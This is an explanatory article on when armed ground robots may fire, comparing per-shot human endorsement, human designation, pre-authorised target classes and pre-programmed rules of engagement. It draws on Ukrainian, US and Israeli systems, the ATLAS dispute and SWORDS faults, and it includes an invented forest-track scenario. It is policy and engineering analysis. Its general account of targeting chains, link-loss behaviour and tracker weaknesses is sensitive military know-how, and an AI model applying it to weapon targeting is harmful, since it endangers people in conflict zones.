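# When may an armed ground robot fire? Human endorsement, human designation, specified target sets and pre-programmed rules of engagement

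## What decides when an armed ground robot may fire

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that carries a weapon, usually a machine gun or a grenade launcher. A soldier usually drives and aims it from a distance over a radio, satellite or cable link, which is usually called teleoperation. Weapon release is the act or signal that lets the weapon fire, and the release criterion is the condition that must be met first. Armies, manufacturers and lawyers disagree about what that criterion should be. A person might have to approve every shot, or might choose a target and let the robot determine when to fire. The robot might also fire at anything in a class of targets that a person authorised beforehand, or apply rules of engagement that someone wrote in advance.

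### The robots in use

Most of the recent combat experience comes from Ukraine. One of the better-known machines there is DevDroid's Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a .50-calibre M2 Browning machine gun. According to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026), an operator runs it from a tablet. It has narrow-angle, wide-angle and thermal cameras, a ballistic computer for aiming, and recognition software that its makers trained on combat footage. One software mode flags any movement, and another can detect enemy soldiers more than 2,000 feet (about 600 m) away.

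In the summer of 2025, a single Droid helped hold ground against Russian attacks for 45 days. It left its post briefly every two days so that a team more than two miles behind the front could service and reload it, according to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that drones overhead spotted movement and passed targeting data to the remote operator.

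Ukrainian units also attack with such machines. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an action north of Dobropillya in which operators used two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad, with no infantry alongside. Russian channels claimed that 28 robots made a much larger attack near Lyman in late October 2026, two of them with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, eighteen with disposable launchers and eight with explosive charges. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) treats both the number and the outcome as unconfirmed.

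Military Times reported in 2026 that a human operator almost always controls the robots in use, usually over the satellite internet service Starlink. In news from the front, "autonomous" may therefore refer only to driving. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN reported the "first autonomous combat mission" by a ground robot, in which software steered the robot for nearly 20 km along a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand. The mission did not involve firing.

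Most missions involve no shooting. Ukrainian ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The monthly figures in 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) add up to about 171,000 for the first ten months of the year. It is hard to tell how many of these missions were armed, because sources label them differently. dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026) describes March's total as "combat and logistical" missions, while the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) presents the same series as logistics and evacuation. President Zelenskyy cited more than 20,000 "combat missions" in the first quarter, but they can hardly all have been armed,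 since missions of every kind totalled about 24,500 in those months.

The clearest breakdown of ground-robot tasks covers only the 3rd Assault Brigade. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, reports that about 19 of every 20 of the brigade's ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. At that rate, the whole force would have carried out about 600 combat missions in October. That is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the brigade has its own ground-robot battalion and may not be typical, and the ministry's total may exclude combat. The 80 percent figure in Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* is the share of the brigade's logistics that robots carry, so it isn't comparable. A co-founder of Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, also said that "a very small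 number" of them fight, but that combat missions are becoming more common each month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*).

Russia fields ground robots too. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 of them in 2026 by late November, according to LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026). The ministry says that it has video of every hit and that the losses have largely hurt Russian supply.

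### From sensing to firing

A shot is the last part of a longer sequence. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the military names for it, "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain": Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces eight decades in which engineers automated one part of it after another. For a ground robot it is useful to separate eight steps:

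1. Detect: notice that something stands out from the background, such as a warm patch that moves.
2. Classify: establish what kind of thing it is, such as a person, a deer or a truck.
3. Identify: establish whose it is or who they are, such as an enemy soldier, a friendly one or a farmer.
4. Select: single out this object, and not another, as the candidate for attack.
5. Decide: settle whether force against it is permitted and wanted.
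6. Aim: lay the gun on it and keep it there.
7. Fire.
8. Assess: find out what the shot did and whether another should follow.

Classifying a person by sensor pattern is different from identifying them as an enemy. A camera registers shape, heat and movement, and software compares these with a target profile, the sensor pattern that it treats as a target. "Upright, warm, walking, holding something long" could be a target profile, but "enemy fighter" could not, because it describes a person's allegiance and conduct, which the software has to infer from the pattern. A manufacturer that advertises a mode for finding enemy soldiers is therefore claiming that the software can make this inference as well as detect the pattern.

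### The four release criteria

Under *per-shot endorsement*, a person must approve each shot or burst at the time of firing. Before that, software may find the target, keep the gun aimed at it and draw a box around it on the operator's screen. Such a proposal is called a nomination.

Under *human designation*, a person picks one particular target. The machine then tracks it and chooses when to fire, for instance when the target comes out from behind a tree. The person's decision covers only that target and may come seconds or minutes before the shot.

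A *specified target set* is a class of targets, such as tanks, that a person has authorised in advance and that the machine recognises on its own. The person never sees the individual target before the weapon fires. Work describes older American weapons of this kind, most of them for use at sea or from the air. Their software compared what the sensors found with a library of approved targets, and the weapons did not attack anything outside it. Their designers also limited the area and duration of the search.

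Rules of engagement (ROE) are a force's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. A sentry might have orders to fire only on people who have crossed a certain stream, or only if they shoot first. With *pre-programmed ROE*, someone writes such rules as conditions that the machine itself checks before it fires. Under a specified target set, a tank that matches the profile is open to attack, whereas under pre-programmed ROE the match is one condition among several. The others may concern what the target is doing, where it is and who is nearby. Some would have to deal with people who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), meaning fighters who have surrendered or whom wounds or capture have put out of action. The law protects them from attack.

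The table sets out who does what under each criterion.

| Step | Per-shot endorsement | Human designation | Specified target set | Pre-programmed ROE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, classify | Person or machine | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person, perhaps with machine advice | Person, perhaps with machine advice | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person, perhaps from a nomination | Person | Machine, within the class | Machine, within the rules |
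| Decide | Person, for each shot or burst | Person, once for each target | Person, in advance, for the whole class | Person writes the conditions in advance; machine applies them |
| Aim | Person or machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Fire | Person gives the signal | Machine picks the moment | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person or machine | Machine, unless a person is watching | Machine, unless a person is watching |

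Designers can add a veto window, a limited time in which a person can stop a shot, to any criterion that lets the robot fire by itself. This can look like endorsement on a screen, since in both cases a box appears and the operator has a button. But if the operator is distracted or the link fails, a robot with a veto window fires, while one that needs endorsement does not.

Ukraine's teleoperated guns seem to belong under per-shot endorsement. But an operator could instead mark a target and let software track it and time the shot, and the Droid already has tracking software.

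### Loops and official categories

Most public debate uses other vocabularies, one of which places the person in, on or out of "the loop". Work explains that a system with a human in the loop performs a task and waits for the person to act before it continues, whereas a system with a human on the loop can sense, decide and act by itself while a person supervises and can abort. Out of the loop means that nobody can step in once the system is running.

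The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides the other vocabulary and also attaches approval requirements to its categories. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

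| Release criterion | Place of the person | US category |
|---|---|---|
| Per-shot endorsement | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Human designation | In the loop for selection; on or out of it for firing | Semi-autonomous |
| Specified target set or pre-programmed ROE, with a veto window | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Specified target set or pre-programmed ROE, without one | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

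Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category. Human designation shows why the match is only rough. The Department of Defense lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, provided the operator still decides which targets to engage. The category therefore includes both a gun that needs a person's approval for each burst and a gun that automatically times its fire after a person has marked a target, even though nobody has to be in the loop when the second gun fires.

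The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hard to draw for specified target sets. The Department of Defense treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", so a weapon that attacks it can be semi-autonomous. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model is only a type of target. Just Security tests this distinction with the case of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which people on foot can do even more easily, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now look for the tanks one by one.

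The Department of Defense classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so "on the loop" is not an official category between semi-autonomous and autonomous, although Just Security describes three levels. The official category depends on who selected the target, while "the loop" refers to whether a person can still act. Giving an operator time to veto an attack therefore doesn't make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous, because the weapon still selected the target.

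Under Work's simple test, a human chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a human activates it. The test works well for a torpedo or a missile but badly for a robot left switched on at a crossroads, because all of the robot's targets appear after activation, even those an operator picks by hand.

A software setting or a standing order can also move the same machine into a different category. Just Security cites the Altius, an aerial drone that its maker Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop", although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each attack. Official usage is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, contrasts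 "human in the loop" systems, where a human initiates actions, with systems where AI initiates them and humans monitor. A robot that nominates a target and waits for approval does not fit neatly into either category, because the software starts the process but a person must still approve the shot.

### Three figures on a forest track

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A robot with a machine gun watches a forest track at night. Its thermal camera detects three figures 400 m away, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. One is carrying something long. The robot's link to its operator sometimes drops.

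At that pace the figures will reach the robot in 400 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 267 seconds, or about four and a half minutes. They cover 15 m every ten seconds without a signal. Software that detects people at 600 m would have flagged them more than two minutes earlier. None of this shows who they are. They could be enemy infiltrators, soldiers from the robot's own side returning from a forward post, or villagers leaving at night because travelling by day is too dangerous. The long object could be a rifle, a spade or a folded stretcher.

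With per-shot endorsement, an operator who sees three pale shapes on a screen must approve each burst before the robot fires. If the link is down, the robot does not fire. With human designation, the operator marks one of the shapes, a figure with a long object, and the robot follows that figure and fires when it has a clear line of fire. The two figures walking beside the marked one are not targets. If the link drops after the operator has marked the figure, the robot may still be able to fire, and the operator may be unable to cancel the mark.

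Now suppose that at dusk a commander authorised a target set consisting of armed people on this track between ten at night and four in the morning. The software must then determine whether the person carrying the long object counts as armed, and perhaps whether two people walking with an armed person also do. If the commander had authorised only vehicles, the robot would not be authorised to fire on these three people.

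Pre-programmed ROE would require the robot to check more conditions after a match before it fires. It might have to establish that the figures are inside the permitted area, that no friendly patrol is due, that one of them has a weapon and has pointed or fired it, and that nobody has raised their hands or is being carried. Whoever wrote the rules would also have had to decide what the robot does when its camera cannot establish one of these conditions. At 400 m in the dark, that could be true of most of them.

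## A person endorses every shot

Under per-shot endorsement, the robot does not fire unless a person approves the shot. That person is usually looking at a screen hundreds of metres or many kilometres from the gun. The picture or the command can arrive late, and the people in the picture keep moving in the meantime. Much of the engineering deals with this distance and delay.

### From the operator's screen to the gun

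The operator watches video from the robot's cameras, usually a daylight or thermal image with an aiming mark on it. Lopez (2014), in *Remote lethality*, interviewed Robert Testa, who led the technical work on remote weapons at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal. His team wanted the video to lag by no more than 250 milliseconds, roughly the delay at which people start to notice that the aiming mark is slow to follow the joystick. The guns fired about ten rounds a second, so even with a 250-millisecond lag, two or three rounds could leave the barrel before the operator saw that a man had dropped his rifle.

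Designers require more than one action before the gun fires, so that a single accidental press doesn't fire it. The US patent *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024) describes one arrangement, with robotic combat vehicles as an example. The weapon fires only if it receives three separate signals: one that gives control to the robot's software, one from the operator's arming switch, and a trigger signal. The software finds a target, locks on to it and sends the operator a request, which may include still images, the type of threat and a map of friendly positions. If the operator agrees and arms the weapon, the software sends the trigger signal.

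Before firing, the software checks that the approved target is still the one in its sights. It must have tracked that target with high confidence since requesting approval, and the approval must have arrived within a set time. Without the tracking check, an approval meant for a man with a rifle could be applied to someone who walked in front of him. The time limit keeps the design close to per-shot endorsement. If an approval stayed valid for ten minutes, the machine would choose when to fire, which would make the arrangement human designation.

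The patent asserts that with these barriers "unintended firing will not happen", but at best that is true only of equipment faults. If an operator mistakes a stretcher party for an enemy patrol and approves the shot, the barriers will not prevent it.

Testa's rule was that if the signal fails, the weapon "will stop doing what it's doing and won't start doing something it's not". In the patent, a severe fault on any of the channels likewise puts the system into a safe state. A command that arrives late can be worse than one that never arrives. On early versions of SWORDS, a robot that the US Army later sent to Iraq, a weak signal could delay commands by up to eight seconds, according to a press report that the blogger jjwiseman (2007) reproduced. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 12 m in that time. Engineers then changed the robots to ignore any command that did not arrive right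 away.

### Three arrangements called "human in the loop"

ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* points out that "in the loop" could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for its mission. People use the phrase for at least three arrangements with armed robots.

In the most hands-on version, the operator finds someone by panning the camera, decides that they are an enemy, aims and pulls the trigger. In another version, software finds the target and the operator approves it. The US Marine Corps has chosen a machine gun of this kind, the Bullfrog, for a system that defends against drones. According to TechSpot, the gun can detect, identify and track a target by itself before presenting it to an operator for approval. In the last version, the operator has only a limited time to veto the shot before the weapon fires.

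Descriptions of weapons often blur the difference between endorsement, where the weapon fires only if the operator approves, and a veto window, where it fires unless the operator objects. For example, Popular Science's *Russia is building a tank that can pick its own targets* reports that an operator of Russia's Armata tank would review the target that the tank's automated systems had picked and "either approve the shot or call it off". This wording leaves unclear whether the tank would fire if the operator did nothing.

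The line between finding a target and approving it is also hard to draw. Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on target selection, but there is no generally accepted account of what selecting a target involves (Sari 2026). If software lists six objects and a gunner taps one, both have done some of the selecting.

### Sharkey's levels and the dispute over ATLAS

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, sets out a finer scale of human control in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He adapted it from research on how people supervise machines.

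| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Could be acceptable, if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
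| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

A person can endorse each shot at any of levels 1 to 3, so Sharkey accepts some forms of per-shot endorsement and rejects another. His reasons are psychological. People can judge quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and stress or hurry easily disrupts slow judgement. When people judge quickly, they overlook ambiguity, invent intentions and ignore whatever is out of view. In one of Sharkey's examples, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and thinks they are loading rifles. In another, a man firing a gun looks hostile until someone notices the wolf hunting his goats.

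People who judge quickly also tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. Sharkey rejects level 3 for this reason, citing an experiment in which people who approved a computer's recommendations were less accurate when the recommendations were wrong.

Sharkey also objects to level 4 because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes within a short window, which leaves no time for doubt. He argues that this undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. An operator who is unsure whether a figure is a farmer has to act to save him, whereas under endorsement the same doubt is a reason to do nothing, and the robot does not fire.

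Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly modified version of the scale. At their level 4, a human supervisor can override the program and abort the attack, but they don't mention a time limit. They also propose rules that would set the required level for each use of a weapon, based on factors such as where the weapon will operate and how it performs its task.

Sharkey publicly raised his objection to vetoes in 2019, during a dispute over ATLAS, an experimental US Army aid that searches infrared video for targets and helps a vehicle's gunner aim at them. In a notice to industry, the Army had asked for a system that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than gunners do by hand. Defense One's *US Military Changing 'Killing Machine' Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) reports that a headline about "AI-powered killing machines" led the Army to revise the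 notice. Gizmodo's *U.S. Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres* quotes the new text, in which the Army promised to evaluate all uses of machine learning in the programme against the Defense Department's legal and ethical standards.

Some reports described those standards as allowing humans to veto an armed robot's actions. Sharkey told Army Technology that the word veto "raises alarm bells". He would not call it meaningful human control if the robot chose the target and the person could only veto the choice, because meaningful human control requires a person to deliberate on whether potential targets are legitimate before every attack.

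"Veto" seems to have been the reporters' paraphrase. The directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* pointed out that this does not require a human in the loop. ATLAS, as the Army described it, had no veto window either. According to Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), the software would list "objects of interest", and the crew could add to or delete from the list. The gun would then turn towards the object they chose so that the gunner could examine it through the sights, but it could not fire until a soldier pressed a palm switch. This arrangement is closest to Sharkey's level 2.

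A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) later tried the system on a test range in Maryland. He released the safety and tapped a target on a touchscreen, and an unmanned turret 20 yards away turned to aim its 50 mm cannon at the target. The Army had disabled the fire button for visitors.

ATLAS could still move towards the levels that Sharkey rejects. The Army planned to add software that would rank targets by threat, and Sharkey specifically criticizes ranked lists because people tend to accept the top item. What one approval covers is also unclear. When the reporter tapped a group of infantry dummies, the system selected a burst of several airbursting shells and set the detonation points to match the group's shape. An operator who approves such a burst approves an attack on everyone in the group, perhaps after looking closely at only one of them.

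On much of this equipment, an army chooses to require endorsement and could drop the requirement. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, worried that the approval step "could easily be eliminated", and Breaking Defense agreed that someone could rig a motor to press the switch. The Army's acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, told Breaking Defense that the service might explore a less hands-on form of control in future. Testa said in 2014 that his team could "easily" make its remote weapons aim and engage targets autonomously, but that military doctrine and unreliable recognition were obstacles.

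### Who fires the robots in the field

SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun. Dean and Zecca (2006) presented it for its maker, Foster-Miller, and the US Army in *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)*, under the heading "Gunner in the Loop". A soldier up to 800 m away watched through the robot's cameras, aimed and fired. The Army asked for safety changes: the robot could not fire while moving, the soldier had to arm and fire in a fixed sequence, the controls showed when communications were poor, and a kill switch could shut the robot down. In tests, operators had trouble acquiring and tracking targets until they received more training, and they had no range measurement.

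The Army sent SWORDS to Iraq in 2007, and accounts of what went wrong differ. Kevin Fahey, the executive in charge of the Army's ground combat systems, said the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* quotes him as saying that "everybody lost confidence in it". In Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq*, Foster-Miller acknowledged three uncommanded movements and blamed a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide down a hill. The company said all three came before the robot's 2006 safety certification, according to Engadget's *Army brings armed robots home from Iraq over control issues*. Defense One's later claim that the military ended the programme because the robot moved its gun "chaotically" is therefore doubtful.

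SWORDS had not fired at a hostile target in Iraq by April 2008, according to a Popular Mechanics clarification that opswarfare (2008) quotes. It is useful evidence about safety design and soldiers' trust, but it can't show how well endorsement works in a fight. Its faults also show that no release criterion, including a soldier's approval of each shot, can stop a bad solder joint from swinging a loaded gun towards friendly troops.

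Israel has used remotely fired guns for much longer. Its Sentry-Tech system has 7.62 mm machine guns on towers along the Gaza border, and observers activate them from a command centre, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*. *What is an occupying army to do* describes soldiers in an operations room who aim and fire with a joystick while watching a monitor. The operators are women aged 19 and 20, according to The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*.

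Harris (2016) visited a spot on the fence where eight Hamas fighters had come out of a tunnel two years earlier. Soldiers in an observation room controlled a camera and a machine gun permanently installed there. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) reports that Israel has since put remote-controlled guns in the West Bank as well, and that it patrols some borders with an armed robotic vehicle. A tower gun is an easier case than a robot in a wood, because it doesn't move and its operators watch the same strip of land every day. One Israeli border robot, the Jaguar, does move. The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* reports that a human "usually" operates it remotely, which suggests there may be exceptions.

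In Ukraine, the Droid TW's software alerts the operator when it notices movement, as Yurii Poritskyi, who runs the robot's maker, DevDroid, explained in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. Litnarovych, in *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision*, also describes the cameras and software as an aid that helps operators identify targets faster. News from the front can make the robot sound as if it acts alone. RazomUA's *Droid TW‑7.62 by DevDroid repelled an assault* reports that the robot detected two Russian soldiers in an ambush "and killed them", but also that an operator from a unit called Disney Squad was running it.

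The Buria is a turret with an automatic grenade launcher that soldiers can mount on several kinds of robot. Its maker, Frontline Robotics, says operators control its fire remotely from relatively safe places (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian-made Buria turret with 2 km engagement range*). Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline told News Anyway that two operators "20, 40, 50 kilometers out of the zone" drive the robot along forest lines to stop small groups of Russian infiltrators. The same article says the robot drives "autonomously" towards Russian positions, which conflicts with Rozhkov's account of operators driving it. It also says the turret can operate autonomously for up to 48 hours, which probably refers to how long it can stay in the field.

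The Buria can also fire from cover, with no direct view of its target, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New Robot Fires Grenades Without Seeing the Target*. The operator then has to rely on a source other than the turret's camera, such as a drone or a human observer. A person still approves the shot, but that decision is no more reliable than the source's view of the target and the reported location.

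### What supporters value and what they give up

Supporters of endorsement want a human to judge each potential target at the time of the shot. Asked about AI, Ryan McCarthy, then the US Army's undersecretary, told Breaking Defense that "a human can understand context". Don Reago, who directed the Army laboratory behind ATLAS, said the software might, for example, report "a human who appears to be carrying a weapon", but the soldier would have to determine whether that person was hostile.

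The timing of the decision also matters. Sharkey wants the operator to know the situation around the target when the attack starts, to be able to react if the target's legitimacy changes, and to have a quick way to stop. For example, a fighter who is a lawful target when the camera first detects him may have his hands up in surrender twenty seconds later. A person who decides at the moment of firing can take the surrender into account. If the person decided earlier, either the machine has to detect the surrender or someone who can still call off the shot has to be watching.

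Endorsement also means that a named person decides on each shot. Paul Scharre, an analyst and former Army Ranger, told Breaking Defense that operators would be more cautious if their training made clear that they could face a court-martial for every dead civilian or friendly soldier. That threat works only if an investigator can establish who approved the shot.

In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee describes human confirmation as a safety measure more than an ethical one. Recognition software had classed a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. This is a strong reason for now, but better software would weaken it without weakening the argument about a named decision-maker.

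Supporters accept that requiring a person to endorse every shot has drawbacks. It slows firing. Breaking Defense noted in 2020 that the side that sees the other and fires first usually survives a tank battle, and that ATLAS would be even faster if the Army let the software fire. It also limits range, because a robot that drove beyond radio contact would lose its gunner, which Testa believed US policy did not allow. He also worried about soldiers whose lives depend on a gun that stops whenever messages drop out.

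Endorsement also requires people. Udvare reported in 2018 that the control vehicle for Wingman, a US Army experiment with one armed robotic vehicle, carried five soldiers, including one to operate the robot and another to operate its weapon. Jamming and heavy workloads can increase all these demands. Approval may also lose its value under pressure, since operators may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can no longer evaluate, as The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* warns.

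### The forest track under endorsement

On the forest track, the software alerts the operator to the three figures 400 m away, and the operator radios the neighbouring unit to ask whether it has a patrol out. A minute later the unit replies that it does not, and the figures are now 310 m away. They could still be infiltrators or villagers, so the operator waits.

With a ten-second veto window instead, the robot would have fired when the figures were at 385 m and the operator was still on the radio.

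At 150 m the long object looks like a rifle, and the operator arms the gun. The figure in front stops and raises both hands. The operator doesn't fire and has no command to cancel. But suppose the link had dropped just before this, and the three were infiltrators who did not intend to surrender. They would need 100 seconds to reach the robot, and the robot would not fire at them unless the link came back.

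Finally, suppose the link holds and the leading figure shoots at the robot. The operator approves a burst, and the shooter falls. The other two bend over him. A second burst needs a new approval, but on a thermal image at 150 m, the operator may not be able to tell whether they are picking up the rifle or dragging a wounded man off the track.

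## A person designates the target and the machine fires

With human designation, the operator marks a target once, and software follows it from one video frame to the next until it calculates that a shot will hit. By then the operator may have lost contact with the robot. Some rifle sights and small attack drones already work roughly this way. Ground robots can carry similar equipment, but most of the evidence about how it performs in combat comes from aircraft.

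### A sight that times the shot

SMASH, a computerised rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, is a simple example because the person who picks the target is also holding the gun. The sight draws a box around a possible target, and the shooter locks on to it with a switch on the front of the rifle (Wasserbly, 2023). The shooter then holds down the trigger and moves the crosshairs to an aiming point that the sight displays, and the rifle fires when the two line up, according to a company representative quoted in *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020).

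According to Defense Update, the sight calculates the aiming point from the range, the tilt of the gun and the target's movement, so the point is slightly ahead of a man walking across the view. The sight shows a "no fire" warning when the bullet would probably miss or hit something else. The shooter can also switch to manual and fire the rifle normally. Smart Shooter reports in its brochure *SMASH 3000* that both trainees and experienced soldiers hit a moving target at 100 m with 80 percent of their first shots. The company calls these "sample test results" and doesn't give the number of shots.

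SMASH is a mild form of designation. The computer times the shot, but it can fire only while the shooter holds the trigger, so the shooter can still cancel by releasing it.

The same sight fits on a remote-controlled mount called SMASH Hopper. The robot maker Roboteam has put the mount on a ground robot that two people can carry, according to Defense Advancement's *Tactical Ground Robot Now Integrated with SMASH Technology* (2022). TWZ's *Little Radar-Toting Robotic Gun Vehicle Aims To Protect Squads From Drones* describes the mount on a six-wheeled vehicle, the Hunter WOLF, where the operator aims with a tablet-style controller. According to Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026), the current version can lock on to ground targets 800 m away by day and 500 m away at night, and has both an automatic and a manual "engagement cycle".

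Company sources told Janes (2020) that safety features ensure that only the operator can fire the Hopper. That could mean that the operator has to hold the trigger until the shot, as with the rifle, or press it once and leave the software to fire. A broken link stops a gun that needs a continuous trigger signal, but a robot that needs only one press could fire after the operator has lost sight of the target. Smart Shooter's brochure does not specify which method the automatic cycle uses.

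### Finishing an attack after the signal has gone

Some attack drones use this arrangement. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian strike on abandoned warehouses where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. Russian jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, which can steer itself in the final part of an attack. Its pilot and navigator compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed on the building and locked on to it. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building. Nobody could tell whether the explosion had hurt any Russian soldiers.

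Ukrainian manufacturers now sell this function as a small add-on. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains that a pilot can select any object on the screen, and the drone continues towards it if the connection falters. One developer, The Fourth Law, makes a version that lets an operator mark a vehicle moving at 80 km/h from up to 1,000 m away, DroneXL (2026) reports. The American Switchblade 600 drone could also pursue a selected target after losing its data link, according to Just Security.

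Ukrainian firms design such modules to work on ground vehicles and gun turrets as well as aircraft, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Why its supporters prefer it

The strongest argument for designation is that it gives the machine only the tasks that people do badly. Suppose a marked man is visible for one second as he walks past a 1.5 m gap between two trees. Video lag and the operator's reaction time each take a quarter of a second, and the command still has to travel back to the gun, whereas software on the robot can use the whole second.

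The operator doesn't have to hurry. The Bumblebee's crew could study the building before committing to the attack because they did not also have to fly the last stretch through jamming. This partly answers Sharkey's complaint about snap judgements, since the machine does the part that has to be fast. BAE Systems, which has an interest in the argument because it makes guided weapons, similarly argues that people choose the target, but that human decisions and radio messages are too slow for the last few seconds of an attack.

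Designation also limits what the machine may do by itself. If the link fails, the robot may finish one attack that a person chose, but it may not look for somebody else to shoot.

Smart Shooter applies the argument to hostage-taking. The shooter selects the gunman behind the hostage and pulls the trigger, and the computer waits to fire until the shot is clear. A computer may well time that shot better than a frightened soldier. But the hostage and the gunman are both moving and are only centimetres apart, so the tracking must also be nearly perfect.

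CSIS puts the success rate of attack drones at 10–20 percent under manual control and around 70–80 percent with autonomous guidance at the end of the flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told Kyiv Independent that one brigade's rate rose from 20 to 80 percent. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten test launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit, but that result is statistically compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 74 percent. Defence Matters points out that nobody has published independent test data.

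Even if these figures are right, a hit rate measures only how often the drone reached the marked object. It doesn't show what the other drones struck, or whether the marked object was still a proper target when the drone arrived.

### How a designation goes stale

The operator designates a target based on what the screen shows at that moment. Before the robot fires, the software may start tracking the wrong person, the designated person may stop being a lawful target, or someone else may walk into the line of fire.

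Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, and a shadow or a branch can change the patch enough to break the lock. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. She also cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that such drones still had trouble following moving targets.

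Azhnyuk's newer software tries to recognise the target as it passes through shadows and trees instead of tracking a set of pixels. This should make the drone less likely to lose its target, but among people on foot it could follow the wrong person. If two men in the same uniform go behind a bush and one comes out, he will match the description of "soldier" whether or not he is the one the operator marked. Smart Shooter claims that SMASH can follow a target "even through a crowd", but its brochure gives no test results.

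The New York Times watched an easier trial, in which an unarmed drone with a tracking module from another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, followed a black SUV through every turn for half an hour. The SUV was driving among open fields in daylight, with no other traffic to confuse the software. When the test pilot turned the drone around, the system briefly gave him the option to lock onto the van he was sitting in. This kind of tracker follows whatever the operator puts under the cursor. It has no information about why that object was a target, so it can't detect when the reason no longer applies.

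An operator's ability to keep watching a target after designating it matters most when someone surrenders. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Russian soldiers surrendered to a wheeled robot carrying 138 pounds (63 kg) of explosives, while drones overhead filmed them holding cardboard signs. A person watching could read the signs. But if an operator had marked one of these men a minute earlier and then lost the link, a pixel tracker would have kept tracking him despite his sign.

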